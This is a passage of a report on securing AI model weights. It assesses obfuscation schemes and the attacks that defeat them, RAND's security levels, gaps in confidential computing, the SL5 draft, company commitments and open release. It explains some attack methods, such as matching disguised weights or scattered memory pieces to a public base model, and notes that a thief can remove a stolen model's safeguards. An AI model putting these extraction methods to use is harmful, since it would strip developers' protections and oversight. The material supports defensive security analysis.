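The attack needs favourable conditions, though they are realistic for a phone. The attacker controls the device and records everything that reaches the GPU, but doesn't break the TEE. They can identify the public model the victim started from, and they have labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. The tests covered classification tasks on models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and the main accuracy figures come from a single run of each experiment. The tests don't show that Collapse would work on a large model trained privately from scratch. Column directions would still leak from such a model, but the third stage would have no public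 model to match them against.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns with each other, and rows as well, so that no original direction survives on its own. Collapse did no better against it than the black-box baseline on average. They interpret this result cautiously because they used the attack unmodified and left attacks designed for the new scheme to later work. Their caution is justified, since ArrowCloak, the strongest earlier scheme, lasted about a year after it was published in 2025 alongside an attack on its predecessors. New designs keep appearing. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), for example, splits up the filters of image models and hides them among decoys.

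Speed is a problem too. In a Python prototype, one block of BERT, a small language model, took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU's calculations took only about 5 or 6 milliseconds. Nearly all the rest was spent applying the disguise, moving data between the TEE and the GPU, and removing the disguise. A production version would presumably be faster, but the GPU's speed is of limited use if the TEE has to process every intermediate result.

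### Scrambling a server's GPU memory

Obfuscation can also protect a model on a rented server. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers an attacker who can copy the raw contents of a GPU's memory, or record the traffic to it, but cannot access the software that runs the model. That software normally stores weights in long unbroken stretches and in a predictable order, which makes the attacker's job easy. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents around the memory in two-megabyte pieces. It also fills the connection between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

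Jain and colleagues tested the scattering by giving an attacker the model's architecture and one correct input-output pair. The attacker tried different arrangements of the memory pieces until one gave the right answer. In about eight hours, this reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM and up to about 64 megabytes with it. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Reshuffling memory only occasionally didn't slow the model's answers, but loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. The researchers also tested an attack that records traffic on the connection, but simulated it in software because they didn't have the hardware.

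These results are weaker than they look because the attack tested, trying arrangements until one works, is crude. CloakLM moves the weights around but doesn't alter them, so every two-megabyte piece still contains real weights. An attacker might identify the public base model from the weights' statistics, as in *GPUBreach*, and then match the pieces to it, much as Collapse matches columns. CloakLM also offers no protection if an attacker obtains the table that records where each piece went, and an attacker who can read all of a GPU's memory may find it there.

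Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and consider the defence successful if reconstructing the model costs more than training an equivalent one. An attack that fails after eight hours is far too weak a test to show this. They also argue that confidential computing is too slow for many uses, citing a slowdown of 10–20%, but Asad and Grunseid measured a far smaller one on newer GPUs. CloakLM is more useful on hardware that doesn't support confidential computing, or as an addition to it, since the GPU's memory may still hold the weights unencrypted.

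### What theory allows

Cryptography offers stronger obfuscation than any of these tools. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) studied whether an owner could hand out a model that works only with the owner's permission for each input. A simple permission check fails because an attacker who can read the program can find and delete it. They proved that a secure design exists if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for the model. This method scrambles a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two programs it came from, if both are the same size and do the same thing. Known methods are probably far too slow for a large neural network, so the proof shows that strong obfuscation is possible in principle but doesn't provide a usable tool.

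Cheng and colleagues also proved that no design is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Even with a limited number of answers, an attacker can learn an approximate copy. The number of answers sufficient for this grows in proportion to *d*/ε², where *d* measures the complexity of the type of model and ε is the error the attacker will accept. For a very large model, that may be too many queries to be practical, but obfuscation does not increase the number, because the disguised model still has to give useful answers.

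The practical obfuscation tools can only delay attackers and make them do more work, much of which falls on the first attacker. Working out how to defeat ModelObfuscator took research, but the next thief can use the same method in minutes. An owner can respond by changing the obfuscation with each release, which may be enough to protect an app whose model will be out of date in a few months, or to deter a competitor who would otherwise use a free converter. Obfuscation is much less suitable for a model that will stay valuable for years, because a thief can keep the obfuscated copy and wait for a better attack.

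## How far do these controls answer the worry that frontier model weights will be stolen?

Someone who steals the skin cancer classifier from a phone app mainly harms the company that trained it. Stealing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could harm many other people, because the thief can remove its safeguards and use it without the developer monitoring it.

The thief also avoids most of the model's cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs the architecture, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights, partly because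 an engineer can remember it. Based on reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. It then sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

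| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Strong encryption, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that let staff use the weights without reading them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
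| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, noise and delays against side channels |

In RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY, access control and encryption belong to SL1 and SL2, the TEE to SL4, and random delays to SL5. A company could encrypt its stored weights, restrict access to them and reasonably claim to have followed much of the entry, but still stop only amateurs and opportunists.

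Like CONF COMPUTE, RAND's SL3 is meant to hide weights from engineers, but it relies mainly on software. Engineers send requests to an interface that returns results but not weights. The interface needs careful design, because a function that returned even one weight per call would let someone copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

RAND doesn't list MODEL OBFUSCATION as a measure for any level. It left out AI-specific measures with little evidence behind them, though it doesn't give obfuscation as an example. The later attacks on ModelObfuscator and ArrowCloak suggest that RAND was right to omit it.

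RAND asks for confidential computing at SL4 "when available", and only on certain conditions:

- The TEE must resist physical attack. RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

The usual key-release procedure doesn't meet the second condition, because the owner keeps the key in a separate key management system. RAND's version removes that system as a target, but the owner still has to get the weights into the TEE and needs attestation to know that the TEE is genuine.

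### Which attackers the controls stop

Confidential computing works best against a curious administrator at a cloud provider. It also helps against criminals who break into a server's operating system, but they may find it easier to get around the TEE by stealing the login of someone who is allowed to release the key, or by finding a less protected copy of the weights elsewhere in the company.

CONF COMPUTE is the only one of the three controls aimed at insiders and at theft before deployment, but it is awkward to apply there. RAND points out that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally), give staff full access to the weights. Closing off this access will probably slow a developer's research.

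Chipmakers don't promise to stop a state that can physically reach the server, and *TEE.fail* showed that this exclusion matters. A state can also bribe an employee, get its own candidate hired or compromise a supplier. None of the three controls addresses these routes, and RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for gaps in another.

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached the model Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. The newsletter does not describe any theft of the weights, but someone trying to steal weights could abuse a contractor's access in the same way.

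RAND also recommends limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, a measure that none of the three entries mentions. In one example, the limit is 400 kilobytes per hour, at which a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, because a thief could store each weight less precisely or take only part of the model. Copying a tenth of the data would still take almost 30 years. The limit works against anyone copying the weights over the network, whether they are an administrator, a hacker or an employee.

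The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too harmful to legitimate work. The harm to legitimate work is a valid concern for public services. At SL4, RAND suggests capping all output at perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, which for a one-terabyte model is about 1.6 kilobytes, or roughly 400 tokens, per second. If the cap covers a whole data centre, it is far too low for a popular chatbot.

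### Can anyone reach the highest level?

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security specialists, wants AI companies to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work.

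The draft relies first on isolation. Each copy of the weights stays in a single building, on a network with no outside connection, and hardware limits the outgoing bandwidth. Data beyond that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

Confidential computing adds a further layer inside this isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect weights even if an attacker controls the server or physically attacks the chip. They write in the draft that current products fall short, partly because, as described earlier, these products rely on the main processor's TEE and come with no promise of protection against physical attack. Current products also can't stop an attacker from combining several individually approved operations to extract data. Hardware fixes take years, so Thiergart and colleagues urge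 AI companies to start negotiating with chipmakers now.

RAND has since become more optimistic about the narrower task of running finished models. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), developers can already build SL5 facilities for this, using proven technology such as one-way data links. The software in these facilities is fixed, connectivity is limited and few people may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which leaves out most commercial use.

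Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, report from a design exercise that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside". If that's right, a company has to design its data centre around keeping the weights in to reach SL5, because adding the OWASP AI Exchange's controls to an ordinary one won't be enough.

### What developers and governments have committed to

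Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it plans for. It introduced a stronger security standard with Claude Opus 4, and its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. These include two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of permitted software, and early limits on outgoing bandwidth.

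*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard as covering criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It therefore didn't cover a state operation using new methods against Anthropic in particular. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later, especially if AI dramatically accelerated AI research. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy behind these standards, now in its third version, a voluntary framework. Anthropic also helped write the design for confidential inference described earlier, but publishing that design doesn't commit the company to using it.

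OpenAI's policy has been harder to assess. AI Lab Watch, a critic of AI companies' safety plans, found OpenAI's "High" security standard too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company meets it. The standard didn't specify which attackers it was meant to stop.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission released a code of practice in July 2025 to help them comply, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, providers that sign up must give their models and physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life, including against theft. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also accept that appropriate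 measures will often mean at least the state of the art. The cybersecurity requirement is broader than any of the three controls because it covers the whole period from development to deployment.

The US government suggests confidential computing but does not require companies to use it. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) recommend combining it with strict, continuous checks on every user and device. They acknowledge that AI data centres still lack established security standards. RAND's scale may help fill the gap, since the agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) included talks on an SL3 standard and on the SL5 draft.

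Companies' security is probably well below SL5. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 draft, estimated in her talk *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own guess, because nobody publishes the figures. Attack Surface AI also puts frontier developers at about SL3.

### Is the hardware ready?

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body that promotes the technology, argued for it in a submission to the UK government. It mainly argued that attestation gives a model's owner evidence where the owner would otherwise have only contracts and certificates, so the owner can sell access across borders without having to trust every operator. The Consortium concedes that TEEs also need rate limits and monitoring.

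This is a good argument about administrators, but the submission cites RAND's 2024 report in support of confidential computing without mentioning RAND's condition that the TEE must resist physical attack. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, the Consortium's director, Bursell, told an audience that tampering with hardware is "much, much more difficult" than tampering with software. That is true in general, but *TEE.fail* showed that hardware tampering can still be cheap.

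RAND's 2026 security guide is weaker on this point than its 2024 report. On the guide's confidential computing page, RAND repeats, without comment, a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". A reader who relied on that page could put a valuable model on a customer's premises and think it was safe.

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production. Overheads measured since then are low, which removes one obstacle, but the gap in physical protection remains.

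### Is secrecy worth the price?

The best argument against spending heavily on secrecy is that a rival can catch up in other ways, such as copying a model by querying it. Guo and Tomlinson cite cases of this that Anthropic has flagged. None of the three controls prevents such copying, because the attacker needs only the model's answers. The Confidential Computing Consortium itself accepts that extraction through a public interface "cannot be fully prevented".

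Besides the weights, thieves can take the techniques used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal these techniques, some of which a person could explain in a short conversation. If models with openly published weights trail the best closed ones by only a few months, stealing a closed model saves a rival only those months. Security at SL4 or SL5 also slows the daily work of the developer's own researchers.

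The first argument for keeping weights secret is that someone who steals them gets the whole model at once and may leave no trace. An imitation trained on the model's answers usually lacks some of the original's abilities, and collecting those answers takes many queries, which the developer can log and try to block.

A few months could also matter a great deal if AI systems start to automate AI research, the main situation Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They expect a model at that stage to be worth more for its developer's own research than for sale to customers. The developer could then isolate it without giving up much revenue, and outsiders would have no answers to copy. This greatly weakens the argument from copying, at least for models a company keeps to itself. SL5 is much harder to justify for a model already on sale to the public.

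### Would open release be better?

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Guo and Tomlinson list the benefits: anyone can study, modify and run the model, small firms can adapt it without paying to train their own, and users can keep private data on their own machines. Open release therefore spreads the gains beyond the few companies that can afford to train frontier models. It may also improve safety, because independent researchers can examine the model directly instead of relying on what its developer discloses.

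The main objection to releasing model weights is that nobody can undo it. If someone later discovers a dangerous use, the developer can't withdraw the model, fix every copy or stop people from removing its safeguards. RAND takes no general position for or against release and proposes deciding by whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

Supporters of open release still have a reason to want strong security. A developer that plans to publish a model can test it first and hold it back if the results are bad. If the model is stolen, the developer loses that choice, possibly before the tests are finished. Theft also gives the model only to the thief, while open release also gives it to the people who have to defend against its misuse.
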